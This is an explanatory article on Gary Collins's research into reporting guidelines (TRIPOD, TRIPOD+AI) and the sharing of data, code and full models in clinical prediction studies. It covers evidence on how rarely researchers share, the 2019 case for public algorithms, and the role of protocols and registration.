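# Gary Collins on Sharing Data, Code and Models in Clinical Prediction Research

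## The case for publishing the whole model, 2015 to 2019

Gary Collins is a professor of medical statistics at the University of Birmingham who studies how researchers build, test and report clinical prediction models. He previously worked at the University of Oxford for 19 years, where he directed the Centre for Statistics in Medicine. According to the University of Birmingham's *Gary Collins* profile, he set up the international initiative behind TRIPOD in 2010. TRIPOD is a reporting guideline for prediction model studies, a checklist of the minimum that a paper should state. Collins led its 2024 update. The University of Birmingham's *Professor Gary S. Collins PhD* page also lists him as a statistics editor for the *BMJ*.

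A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that combines several facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, into an estimated risk. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a future outcome, such as death within 30 days or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to refer for more tests, treat or reassure. In a lecture, *Reporting guidelines for prognosis research*, Collins (2022) listed more than a dozen models that appear in guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, including QRISK for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and FRAX for the risk of a fracture.

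Researchers build a model from the records of patients whose outcomes they already know, using a statistical method to give each predictor a weight. They usually use logistic regression for short-term outcomes and Cox regression for long-term ones, and more recently they have also used machine learning. A model tends to perform better on the patients it was built from than on others, because some of the patterns in any one dataset are due to chance. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the paper that introduced TRIPOD, therefore strongly recommended external evaluation, usually called external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it. Testing it on a randomly held-back part of the original data is a weaker check. *Use of machine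 learning to analyse routinely collected intensive care unit data*, a 2019 review, noted that those patients do not differ systematically from the rest, so the result may overstate performance.

Such a test measures discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, or c statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 of them should go on to have the outcome.

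### Data, code and the model itself

A research team can share its data, its model and its analytical code (the program that cleaned the data and built and evaluated the model). People often lump these together as "open science", but they serve different purposes. With the data and the code, outsiders can rerun the study and check whether they get the published results, which is what reproducibility means. With only the code, they can read what the team did and perhaps spot a mistake, but they cannot regenerate the paper's numbers. With only the data, they can try their own analysis, but they have to guess at the many small decisions behind the original one.

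To evaluate a prediction model externally, outsiders need the full model, meaning everything required to compute a risk for a new patient. They can then apply it to their own patients, so they don't strictly need the original data or code. This matters in practice because patient records are hard to release, and a regression equation contains none.

An invented example shows how much can hang on one number. Suppose that a team publishes a logistic regression model for death within a year among patients with some cancer:

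log-odds = a + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 0.8 if stage III

Log-odds are a rescaled probability, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The intercept, a, is the log-odds for a 60-year-old without stage III disease, and it sets the general level of risk. For a 70-year-old with stage III disease, the other terms add 0.5 and 0.8, so the log-odds are a + 1.3. If a is −3, the log-odds are −1.7 and the risk is about 15%. If a is −1, they are 0.3 and the risk is about 57%. A doctor could reasonably act on a 57% risk and not on a 15% risk.

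If the paper gives the 0.05 and the 0.8 but leaves out a, a reader can still rank patients. The 70-year-old's odds of dying are about 3.7 times those of a 60-year-old without stage III disease, whatever the value of a. Another hospital can also measure discrimination in its own patients, since the AUC depends only on ranking. But it cannot compute anybody's risk, so it cannot check calibration. Among 1,000 patients like the 70-year-old, the model predicts about 154 deaths if a is −3 and about 574 if a is −1. If 300 of them die, the model predicted either far too few deaths or far too many, and no reader can tell which. The hospital could estimate a new intercept from its own records, but that would create a new model and leave the published one untested.

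In the 2022 lecture, Collins named missing intercepts as a recurrent fault in published models, along with missing baseline survival, the counterpart of the intercept in Cox regression. One of his cases was a COVID-19 model whose developers tried 75 predictors on data from 239 patients, 57 of whom had the outcome. They needed 1,285 patients and 306 outcomes, according to a sample size formula. They tested the model on 60 people and suggested that it might help with triage at hospital admission. They published a nomogram, a chart from which a doctor reads off a score, but no coefficients or intercept. Leaving these out made it harder for others to test the model, which needed outside testing more than most because it was built on so little data.

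Prediction studies often failed to report the full model even before machine learning became popular. In an October 2025 lecture, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, Collins (2025) cited a review of 228 articles that had developed 408 prognostic models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. He presented the review as showing practice in the regression era. In 70% of cases the authors did not report the model, for instance as a full equation or as code. In 78% they did not assess calibration, and in 24% they did not assess discrimination either. In 12% they did not make clear which modelling method they had used. These figures cover one disease, and practice varies. Reviews that Collins cited in 2022 found that calibration was not checked in 46% of studies in general medical journals and 87% of studies in colorectal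 cancer.

Machine learning makes the problem worse because models such as random forests and neural networks are too large to print in a journal. Authors who leave out part of a regression equation could have printed it in a line or two, but "We can't write down a Random Forest", as Collins put it in 2022. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds, each with its own long sequence of splits, and a neural network may have millions of weights. Readers can use these models only if the authors supply the fitted model file or working software.

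### What TRIPOD asked for in 2015

TRIPOD's guidance was much firmer on the equation than on anything else. Collins, Reitsma, Altman and Moons, who formed its steering committee, began with 129 possible items from the literature and merged them into 76. A survey of experts, a three-day meeting in Oxford in 2011 and a good deal of later revision brought the list down to 22. One item is for authors to present the full model, meaning all the regression coefficients and the intercept or the baseline survival at a given time, so that readers can make predictions for individuals. The next part of the checklist is for them to explain how to use the model.

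The guideline asked only for information about the availability of supplementary resources, such as the study protocol, a web calculator and datasets. An author could meet that request by stating that the data were not available. The guideline had no separate item for analytical code. Collins and colleagues also made clear that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or validate a model, so a team could comply in full and still have built a poor model.

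Eleven journals published the statement at the same time, but reporting habits did not change quickly. In his 2022 lecture, Collins cited a study by Najafabadi and colleagues that compared papers from 2012 to 2014 with papers from 2016 and 2017. They found no discernible improvement in reporting overall, although the share of studies that assessed calibration rose from 21% to 87%. Collins added that the sample was small and that little time had passed since 2015, so the comparison provides little evidence about the guideline's long-term effect.

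### The 2019 argument for public algorithms

A checklist can call for a model's equation, but it gives a company no reason to disclose it. In *Predictive analytics in health care* (2019), Van Calster, Wynants, Timmerman, Steyerberg and Collins, the last author, jointly argued that companies have a duty to do so.

They start from a premise few researchers would dispute, that research methods and findings should be transparent. They apply it to artificial intelligence that makes diagnostic or prognostic predictions for individuals, and argue on practical grounds that the algorithm behind any such prediction must be public.

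Publishing the whole model allows independent researchers to validate it externally. Developers choose their own data and measures of success, and there is some evidence that they do not always choose neutrally. In 2025 Collins showed an analysis by White and colleagues of 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of about 97,000 papers. Values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 were unusually common and values just below were unusually rare, which suggests that some researchers adjust their analyses until the AUC crosses a round number. The pattern cannot show that any one paper did this, but it is a reason to want someone other than the developers to test a model.

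Publication also lets researchers see how a model's performance differs between settings and changes over time. One good external result does not show that a model will perform well elsewhere or in later years, a point several of the same authors later made in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). They argued that performance should be expected to vary because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. A model would therefore need repeated testing by many groups, which a developer acting alone is unlikely to manage.

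Finally, publishing the whole model lets others correct it. In the invented example, a hospital that finds the predicted risks consistently too high can lower *a* and keep the weights for age and stage. If stage matters less among its patients, it can reduce the 0.8. In *Calibration* (2019), a group that included Collins warned that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead clinical decisions and do harm, and advised considering an update.

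Van Calster and colleagues consider software that runs the algorithm essential for "black box" machine learning. They are less enthusiastic about online calculators and apps, which they say may help bring a model into use if enough information comes with them. A web page that returns a percentage is convenient for a doctor with one patient but poorly suited to a researcher with 10,000. On its own, it also doesn't show how the percentage is calculated.

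They also write that hiding an algorithm for commercial exploitation is unethical, because nobody can then assess whether it works as advertised or monitor when and how its owner updates it. This judgement rests on a factual premise about what outsiders can find out, and most of the dispute is about that premise. They object only to concealment, so the criticism would not apply to a firm that published its algorithm and charged for installing and supporting it.

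They ask journals and funders to demand maximal transparency for publications on predictive algorithms, and clinical guidelines to recommend only algorithms that are publicly available. The proposal for guidelines would probably have the most effect, because a company that neither publishes in journals nor takes public grants can ignore editors and funders but still has good reason to want its product in a national guideline.

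### The commercial objection

Developers can answer that they need a return on their investment, and that an algorithm anyone may copy will not provide one. This economic concern is real. Price and Rai (2021), two legal scholars writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, argue that secrecy gives unusually strong competitive protection in machine learning, and they expect developers to keep using it. They still favour openness, but for a different reason from the statisticians. Machine learning produces counterintuitive results, which need close scrutiny to separate new hypotheses from spurious correlations. Price and Rai propose using innovation policy to change what developers gain from secrecy, rather than telling them that it is wrong.

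Whether open models could be commercially viable is less clear. In *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs (2022) thought them feasible in principle, since a model costs less to develop than a drug or a device and other industries have long had open-source products. But they also pointed to the lack of incentives from intellectual property, unclear rules on liability, and unsolved engineering questions about safety and infrastructure. The objection therefore doesn't show that secrecy is necessary, though a duty to publish does leave open who pays for the work.

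A second defence is that regulators can inspect a model in confidence, which would protect patients without giving the product to rivals. This meets the safety concern in principle, but doctors and researchers have to take the inspection on trust, often with little other evidence. Rakers, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, searched the literature and the American and European device registers and found 43 such algorithms. They looked for public evidence on each one in papers, technical reports and manufacturers' websites, wrote to the owners, and scored what they found against a Dutch guideline for predictive algorithms. Most of the 43 met fewer than half of its requirements. The descriptions of nine products mentioned artificial intelligence but gave no detail of the technique, and all nine had approval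 from the US Food and Drug Administration or a European CE mark. Rakers and colleagues measured what is public, so their figures don't show how much the regulators had seen.

Confidential inspection also has to continue after approval. A notice of the review *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) describes a challenge for regulators: health data are likely to change over time, which may affect how a device performs. The 2019 article raised the same concern about time, and approval at a single date does not remove it.

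The best answer to the 2019 argument is that outsiders can test a closed product through its outputs. They enter the records of patients whose outcomes they know and compare the predicted risks with those outcomes. This is a proper external evaluation, and it measures discrimination and calibration, overall and for subgroups such as women or older patients, without requiring the formula. The claim that there is "no possibility" of assessing a hidden algorithm is therefore too strong where the owner permits such testing. Collins seems to allow for this. In 2022, speaking alone, he listed several ways to make a model available, including putting it in a public repository such as GitHub, letting researchers obtain predictions for their own dataset, and giving them the code under a non-disclosure agreement.

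Sometimes a model's outputs reveal the whole model. Three queries would be enough to recover the invented cancer model. A 60-year-old without stage III disease gives the value of a, a 70-year-old without it gives the weight for age, and a 60-year-old with it gives the weight for stage. This works only if the tester knows the form of the equation and the product does not round its answers much. A few queries would not recover a random forest with 75 predictors.

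But closed testing has limits that better access to outputs will not remove. The result applies only to the version tested, and outsiders may never learn that the owner has since changed the model, so the 2019 complaint about updates still stands. A hospital can correct the outputs, for example by scaling every risk down, but it cannot change the weight of any one predictor. It also cannot find out how the developers got from their data to their model without the data and the analytical code. And because the owner decides who may run the test and on what terms, the evaluation's independence depends on the owner.

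### Free calculators and the rules for medical devices

Some of Collins's colleagues at Birmingham, though not Collins himself, raised a regulatory problem with openness in *Hidden risks of predictive models in healthcare* (Alderman, Riley and colleagues, 2025). According to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025), a news report on that analysis, many developers do not realise that their software qualifies as a medical device, and the rules rarely influence people who do not know that they apply. Most models are seldom re-evaluated once they are in use, so a decline in performance can go unnoticed. Alderman told Future Medicine that free access to many models "may need to change" if researchers are to evaluate and monitor them in the longer term.

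This is directly relevant to the free web calculator that an academic team puts online and then leaves alone. The argument is about missing oversight, though, and the report includes no count of patients harmed by free calculators and no suggestion that printing an equation in a journal breaks any rule. Alderman also saw the opposite danger, that regulators might set the barriers so high that nobody could create better models.

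A prediction tool needs a "legal manufacturer", and few organisations want the role. *Missing infrastructure for real-world predictive AI impact*, published in June 2026, explains that the manufacturer is responsible for compliance, surveillance after release and responding to incidents, which can deter organisations from maintaining a model for long. For example, the University of Birmingham's *Operating Division* page says the team behind PsyMetRiC, a prediction tool from academic psychiatry, is preparing for approval so that clinicians can use it. Until now, the tool could only display the results of a research project. The university's enterprise arm is considering becoming the manufacturer.

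Defenders of the 2019 position can use that distinction to reply that publishing a model for others to test is different from supplying a tool for patient care. The supplier of such a tool has duties whether the algorithm is public or secret. These duties are harder to meet for academics who give their tool away, because they have no sales revenue to pay for monitoring.

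## How often cancer prediction studies shared data, code and models

Collins was first author of *Open science practices need substantial improvement in prognostic model studies in oncology*, published in January 2024 with Whittle and six other colleagues. The paper reported how often researchers who build cancer prediction models follow open science practices. These are registering a study, publishing its protocol (the detailed plan), and sharing its data, code and results so that others can check and reuse them.

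They searched MEDLINE, a large database of medical journals, for papers from December 2022 that used machine learning to develop a prognostic model for cancer. A method counted as machine learning if the paper's authors called it that. Two reviewers independently screened the records and noted which practices each of the 46 eligible papers followed.

| What the authors of the 46 papers did | Papers |
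|---|---|
| Made a study protocol available | 1 |
| Registered the study | 1 |
| Included a data sharing statement | 35 |
| – offering the data on request | 21 |
| – declaring data sharing "not applicable" | 7 |
| Shared the data | 2 |
| Included a code sharing statement | 12 |
| – offering the code on request | 2 |
| Gave enough information to use the model | 11 |
| Mentioned a reporting guideline | 8 |

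The most serious problem is probably that 35 of the 46 papers described models that other researchers could not apply to new patients and therefore could not test. Privacy is a good reason to withhold patient records, but it does not explain why 34 papers had no statement about code, and it rarely explains a missing model. Commercial plans may account for some of these gaps.

The seven "not applicable" statements are odd, since nobody can build a prediction model without data. Some of these teams may have used registry data they had no right to share, in which case they could have named the registry and explained how to apply for access.

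Only four of the papers used TRIPOD, nearly eight years after its publication. Of the other four that mentioned a guideline, one cited a checklist for clinical AI models and another for trials of AI. The remaining three cited guidelines not written for prediction models, such as the one for diagnostic accuracy studies.

Outsiders have good reason to check models like these. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a 2022 review with Collins as last author, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues judged 128 of 152 models (84%) in cancer papers from 2019 to be at high risk of bias. This was mostly because of faults in the analysis, such as too few patients.

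### How far the result extends

The sample is small, at 46 papers. If we treat it as a random draw from similar papers, the 95% Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that works fairly well with small counts, is about 1% to 15% for data sharing and about 14% to 38% for usable models. The true rate of data sharing could therefore be three times the observed 4% and still be low. These intervals account for chance but not for the choice of one month, one field and one database.

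Whittle, Legha and colleagues, with Collins again as last author, found much the same for protocols and registration in a later review of cancer studies, *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (2026). The review covered papers from June and July 2023 that used any modelling method. Of 287 cancer prediction papers, 89 included an external evaluation. Two of the 89 reported registration, one had an available protocol and four shared code.

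They also found that outsiders seldom test cancer models. In 78 of the 89 papers, the authors evaluated a model they had developed in the same paper, and only three of the 287 papers evaluated models without developing one. Missing equations and model files may be part of the reason, but researchers may also prefer to publish a model of their own. Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye (2026), in the preprint *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology*, suspected this preference in many papers that used SEER, an American cancer registry. Although SEER data are easy to access, only 3% of the 436 such papers they examined from roughly the first seven months of 2023 mentioned a protocol.

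Outside cancer, the figures for sepsis models are similar. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, found available data in four, available code in four, and no protocols or registrations. Models were shared more often in radiomics, which builds them from measurements that software takes from medical images. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* reviewed 257 articles from 2021 and 2022 and found that 128, about half, shared the model, but only 16 had an open dataset and 20 had open code. The radiomics and cancer reviews may have defined a shared model differently, so the 128 of 257 can only be compared roughly with the 11 of 46 in cancer. Still, the figures suggest that the share of usable models varies more between fields than the share of open datasets, which was low in all of them.

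### What "available on request" yields

A data sharing statement describes whether and how others can obtain a paper's data, but it does not show that they can actually get it. In the 2024 review, 21 of the 35 statements offered data on request. The only way to test such an offer is to ask the authors for the data, which several groups have done in other parts of medicine.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak reviewed all the articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. They found 1,792 papers whose authors had written that they would share their data, and contacted those authors. According to metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable*, 254 authors replied and 123 supplied the data, about 7% of those who had offered.

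Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors whose clinical papers had an "on request" statement. Of these, 137 replied and 43 said they were able or willing to share. The abstract gives the success rate as 31%, which counts only those who replied. Out of everyone emailed, the rate is 10%. Even that may be too high, because the team asked only whether the authors would share and did not ask them to send anything.

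Requests to brain imaging researchers have been more successful. In *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026), 52% of requests got a reply and 29% produced something useful. But these requests were for data or further information, and further information is easier to supply than patient records. Researchers were also less likely to reply when the person asking did not know them, as is usual for an independent evaluator.

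The broadest evidence comes from *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which combined 105 earlier studies of sharing in medicine and health. Private requests succeeded 0% to 37% of the time for data and 0% to 23% of the time for code. At the highest rate, about eight of the 21 cancer teams would have supplied their data, compared with one or two at the rate Gabelica and colleagues found. Nobody in these studies asked specifically for the data behind machine learning models for cancer, so these figures are only a guide to the likely scale.

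Statements that data are already public are more reliable, but they also overstate how much data readers can get. Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022), in *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*, took a random sample of 306 cancer articles from 2019. Of these, 59 articles stated that some or all of their data were public, and the team could confirm this for 49, or 16% of the sample. They then checked whether the data had a permanent identifier, a place in a recognised repository, clear access, an open file format and a licence, and found that one dataset had all five.

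That 16% is well above the 4% in the 2024 review, but the samples differ. About a quarter of the 306 articles collected no data from human participants, and many dealt with laboratory work rather than prediction. Across medicine, Hamilton, Hong and colleagues estimated that 8% of articles published from 2016 to 2021 declared their data public and 2% actually shared data publicly. Declarations became more common over time, with no similar increase in actual sharing.

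Journals have been better at getting authors to write data availability statements than at getting them to share data or code. In the 2022 cancer sample, 45 of the 51 articles that needed a statement had one. Fourteen of the 29 articles in journals that required data sharing complied, and none of the six that had to share code did. Policies that merely encouraged sharing seemed to work no better than no policy. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) found that 334 of 487 trial reports in three leading medical journals declared data sharing, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal website.

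In *Peer review of prediction model studies in oncology needs improvement* (2025), another review with Collins as last author, Ma, MacCarthy and colleagues read the open peer review reports on cancer prediction papers published in BioMed Central journals in 2021. Fewer than 1% of these reports addressed departures from the protocol or the availability of data.

Authors may have legitimate reasons for not sending data. Patients may not have consented to wider use of their records, privacy laws differ between countries, and preparing a dataset for others takes time that grants may not cover. But authors usually know about consent and privacy restrictions when they write the paper. In his October 2025 lecture, Collins said that statements should go beyond "available upon reasonable request", and that researchers who cannot share should give an explicit and meaningful reason, such as a legal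 or ethical restriction or commercial ownership. Giving a reason at least keeps other researchers from planning an evaluation around data they will never receive.

### Why protocols and registration count as openness

Shared data and code let outsiders repeat the published analysis, but they don't necessarily reveal the analyses that the team tried and dropped. A team could build 20 models, publish the one with the best AUC and share perfect code for it. Anyone who ran the code would get the published AUC but learn nothing about the other 19 models. This is why Collins treats the protocol and registration as part of openness. Registration is a public record of the study, ideally made before the study begins. With the protocol and registration, readers can compare what the researchers planned with what they did.

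Trying several analyses and keeping the best can make a mediocre model look good by chance. Suppose a model's true AUC is a little under 0.7, and each analysis has a one in four chance of estimating it above 0.7. The chance that at least one of five independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Repeated analyses of the same patients are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

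The best evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from White, Parsons, Collins and Barnett, who reported in 2023 that there were more published AUC values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 than expected. They used a program to search more than 19 million PubMed abstracts for AUC values. If researchers simply report what they find, the values should form a fairly smooth curve. Researchers often use the three thresholds to call a model "acceptable" or "excellent", although the thresholds have no scientific basis. Collins has used the finding to argue for registration and protocols.

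White and colleagues addressed some of the more ordinary explanations. Rounding would create peaks at 0.7 and 0.8, so they excluded values with only one decimal place. Abstracts that listed many models could skew the results, so they repeated the analysis with only the highest AUC from each abstract, and the pattern remained. To check whether journals were rejecting models that fell just short, they looked at papers in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select for novelty or impact, and again found many more values just above 0.8 than just below.

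That last check suggests that the cause lies with authors rather than editors, but it isn't conclusive, because authors may never write up a disappointing model. White and colleagues thought that publication bias probably played some part. They also allowed that some of the reanalysis may be unintentional, done by researchers who believe they are following standard practice. The study covered only abstracts, and a paper's full text may give a more complete account. Whatever the mix of causes, the published AUCs are too high on average, and this probably explains some of the fall in performance that researchers see when they test a model on new patients.

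### Can researchers plan machine learning in advance?

The main objection to protocols is that machine learning is too exploratory for them. In a trial, the researchers can specify the treatment, the outcome and the main comparison before they recruit anyone. A team building a model may try several algorithms, each with many settings, and cannot know which will perform best until it has tested them on the data. Any plan would therefore either soon be out of date or seem too vague to be useful.

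In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) accept that a protocol for this kind of work may have to state that parts of the modelling strategy are still uncertain. They argue that this does not undermine registration, because readers can then see how much flexibility the team had planned and judge the result accordingly.

This seems right, since much of a prediction study is not exploratory. Before fitting anything, a team can decide which patients to include, what outcome to predict and how far ahead, how to handle missing values, and how to measure performance. It can also list the algorithms it will try and the rule for choosing between them. If the team plans to compare six algorithms and keep the one with the best calibration, readers of the protocol will notice if the paper mentions only two. A protocol that leaves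 everything open would not restrain the team, but readers could see that it was open.

Researchers may also worry that a rival will read their plan and publish first. Collins and colleagues point out that ClinicalTrials.gov and the Open Science Framework, two sites that accept registrations and protocols, let researchers keep the details private until publication. Researchers are not required to register prediction studies, whereas registration is normal for clinical trials.

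There is less evidence on whether protocols improve the studies themselves. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction model protocols indicate better adherence to recommended guidelines for study conduct*, with Collins as last author, searched three databases for protocols from the first half of 2022, in any area of medicine, and found only 30. Sixteen gave details of registration and 13 had plans for data sharing. Of the 28 that intended to develop a model, 26 reported a planned sample size, while only one of the 89 cancer papers with an external evaluation in the 2026 review reported a sample size calculation. But researchers who publish a protocol are probably more careful to begin with, so the comparison cannot show that writing a protocol improved their studies.

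A harder problem is that the data often exist before the study does, as they did for half of the 30 protocols. A trial team that registers before recruiting cannot have seen the results, but a team that already has 10,000 patient records can try out its models, write a protocol for the one that worked and register it the next day. The registration date is then weak evidence that the plan came first. It would be stronger evidence if the hospital or registry that holds the records released them only after the team had registered its plan, and publicly recorded the date.

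## Reporting rules for data, code and models, 2024 to early 2026

The 2015 TRIPOD checklist had little on data and no item for analytical code. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published in April 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues replaced it with a checklist that covers both regression and machine learning and has a separate section on open science. They told researchers to stop using the 2015 version.

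Collins and Karel Moons convened the steering group, which drew up 65 candidate items from the old checklist, other guidelines and reviews of machine learning studies. The group put these to a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see the others' ratings and rate again. The first round, in spring 2021, had 170 respondents, and the second, which ended in January 2022, had 200. An item passed if at least 70% of respondents thought it desirable or essential. In July 2022, 28 people attended an online meeting and voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute. The final checklist has 27 items, some with several parts.

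The survey shows what many specialists think a paper should contain but did not test whether such papers lead to better models. In the second round, 145 of the 200 respondents were from the UK, the US, the Netherlands and Canada, and one was from Africa. Only two people in each round listed research funding as a field of work, although funders would have to pay for much of the sharing.

### The open science items

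Item 18 has six parts. Item 18a covers the source of funding and the funders' role in the study, and 18b covers every author's conflicts of interest. Neither gives outsiders a model or code to run, but readers may judge a good result differently if they know that the company selling the model paid for the test.

Under item 18c, authors say where readers can find the protocol or state that they did not prepare one. Under item 18d, they give the registry and registration number or state that they did not register the study. Reporting that there was no protocol or registration satisfies these items and is still useful, because readers can't tell whether a protocol exists if the paper never mentions one.

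Under item 18e, authors should give details of the availability of the study data. According to the notes that accompany the checklist, this means stating where the data are, how to get them and on what conditions, or explaining why the authors cannot share them. The notes also advise against offering data "upon reasonable request" without explaining what makes a request reasonable. Item 18f is the equivalent item for the analytical code.

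The checklist does not specifically cover large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline co-authored by Collins, covers studies of these models and includes code sharing among the practices to report. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 review, applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that few reported sharing code.

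### Analytical code and the model itself

Item 22, in a different part of the checklist, applies only to studies that develop a model. Authors should provide the full model in a form that can be used to make predictions for new patients and tested by third parties. This can be a formula, code, a software object or an application programming interface, which lets another program send patient details and receive a predicted risk. Authors should also report any restrictions on access or reuse.

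Item 18f covers the code that produces the model and results from a dataset, whereas item 22 covers the code that calculates a patient's risk from their details.

Suppose the team behind the invented cancer model from the first section posts all its scripts on GitHub but cannot release the patient records, and its paper reports an AUC without the equation. One script fits a logistic regression of death on age and stage, but it does not contain the coefficients 0.05 and 0.8 or the intercept, because the computer calculates them from the records each time the script runs. The team has met item 18f in full, but the paper fails item 22 because another hospital cannot compute the risk of a 70-year-old with stage III disease.

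If the team had printed the equation but said nothing about its code, the hospital could have tested the model on its own patients. The paper would still have failed 18f, and nobody could have seen how the team handled patients whose stage was missing. For patient safety, leaving out the code is probably less serious than leaving out the equation, since an external evaluation can reveal a bad model whatever the cause.

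Under a matching item, 12g, researchers who test somebody else's model should describe how they calculated its predictions. The method matters because a team that reads scores off a printed chart may not be testing quite the same model as a team that uses the equation.

### Complying without sharing

TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report what is available but does not oblige them to make anything available. For example, a company might report in a paper that it prepared no protocol and did not register its study, that the hospital's ethics approval rules out releasing the data, and that the code is confidential. It might also describe the model as proprietary and explain how outside researchers can apply for predictions under a licence. If the rest of the paper is complete, it complies with the guideline, although the company has published no data, code or model. Only calling the model proprietary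 would be a weaker answer, because the notes on item 22 also ask for the conditions of access.

This is much less than the public algorithms that Collins and his co-authors demanded in 2019. Part of the reason is that reporting guidelines are, as Collins put it in his October 2025 lecture, "Recommendations and guidance, not requirements". The TRIPOD+AI group favours sharing, and calls open science practices crucial because they let other researchers verify findings and evaluate models in new data. It asks journals to enforce the guideline and funders to require a plan for following it. But even perfect enforcement would ensure only that papers include complete statements about sharing, and some of those statements would be refusals to share.

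An explicit refusal to share is still useful because an editor can object to it, a hospital can choose a different model, and reviewers can count how often it happens. But authors may copy a standard sentence from paper to paper, as many already do when they offer data on request.

In his lecture, Collins says researchers should share or give a meaningful reason for not sharing. This rule is less strict than the 2019 article but stricter than the checklist, where the wording of 18c, 18d and 18f, taken literally, allows an unexplained "no". One of his examples of a reason is commercial ownership, which the 2019 article did not accept as a good one. The two positions are compatible, because a reason can explain a refusal without excusing it, but a company could follow the lecture's rule and still keep its algorithm secret.

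In *Reporting on data sharing*, Moher, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that every health research guideline should include an item on data sharing. They wrote as the executive of the EQUATOR Network, which keeps an online library of reporting guidelines. They suggest that researchers may share so little partly because guidelines rarely mentioned it until recently. Even if they are right, another checklist item is unlikely to achieve much by itself, because declarations of public data in medicine have become more common without a similar rise in actual sharing. They also say that meaningful sharing will not happen soon unless somebody pays for it.

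Authors have had little help with the new items beyond the short notes. The 2015 guideline came with a 73-page explanation, but the examples in that explanation deal only with regression. In January 2025, the EQUATOR Network still directed authors to it on the *TRIPOD + AI statement* page, and that October Collins expected the new explanation to appear in 2026.

### When patient data must stay closed

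Researchers often cannot release patient records, even without names, because a rare cancer, an age and a date of surgery can together identify someone in a small town. BMJ's *Data sharing* policy, which covers the publisher's journals, forbids sharing that would compromise anonymity or break a law or licence. Some researchers do not control the data they use. PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance* includes a sample statement for users of CPRD Aurum, a British database of patient records, whose licence forbids them to pass individual records to third parties.

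One reply is controlled access, where the body that holds the records releases them to approved applicants. *Development and external validation of multivariate prediction models for erectile dysfunction*, a 2023 study of men with prostate cancer, is an example. The researchers could not publish their dataset, so they put their code on GitHub and directed readers to the Netherlands Cancer Registry, which supplies data under strict conditions after checking each application against privacy law and its own objectives. Another team could therefore repeat the work if the registry approves its application and can supply the same extract, but everyone without access has to rely on that team's account.

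Another option is to publish artificial records with the same columns as the real ones. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, recommend this when data must stay closed, because it lets others understand, test and reuse the code. If the program runs on 200 made-up patients, a reader knows that it works and can follow each step, but not whether it would produce the published AUC from the real patients. Mistakes can also escape notice. If the hospital recorded a missing cancer stage as 9 and the program treats 9 as a real stage, made-up records without any 9s will not expose the error. Artificial records that closely imitate the real ones would be a better test, but they may also reveal more about real people.

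Researchers can also share their code and model while keeping all the data private. In the 2025 guide *Code Sharing in Healthcare Research*, Hughes-Noehrer, Parkes, Collins and colleagues point out that the barriers to releasing sensitive data generally do not apply to analytical code. Some scripts do contain sensitive details, such as a line that excludes one patient by hospital number, but researchers can usually remove them. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Classifying Preoperative Anxiety*, a 2026 study of patients with hip fractures, follows this approach, with published scripts, exact software versions and instructions for running them, but no patient records.

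Code is useful even without data because papers leave out many decisions about the analysis. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues give the example of multiple imputation, which fills in missing values with several plausible estimates. Two teams can both report using it, make different choices in their programs and get different results. Papers also tend to omit how researchers coded categories such as cancer stage, and the "seed" that fixes a program's random choices. A reader can check all this in the code but cannot use it to detect errors in the data.

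If researchers also share the model, a good result at another hospital would show that it works elsewhere. That matters more than whether the original paper's numbers were right, which such a result would not prove.

Researchers need to check a model file before releasing it, because some files contain patient data. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored records of earlier ones, so publishing the model also publishes those records. An ordinary regression file can also contain patient data, because the standard regression functions in R, a widely used statistics program, save a copy of the data with the fitted model unless the user turns this off. Researchers can avoid this by publishing only the regression equation, which contains no patient records.

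### The BMJ's requirement

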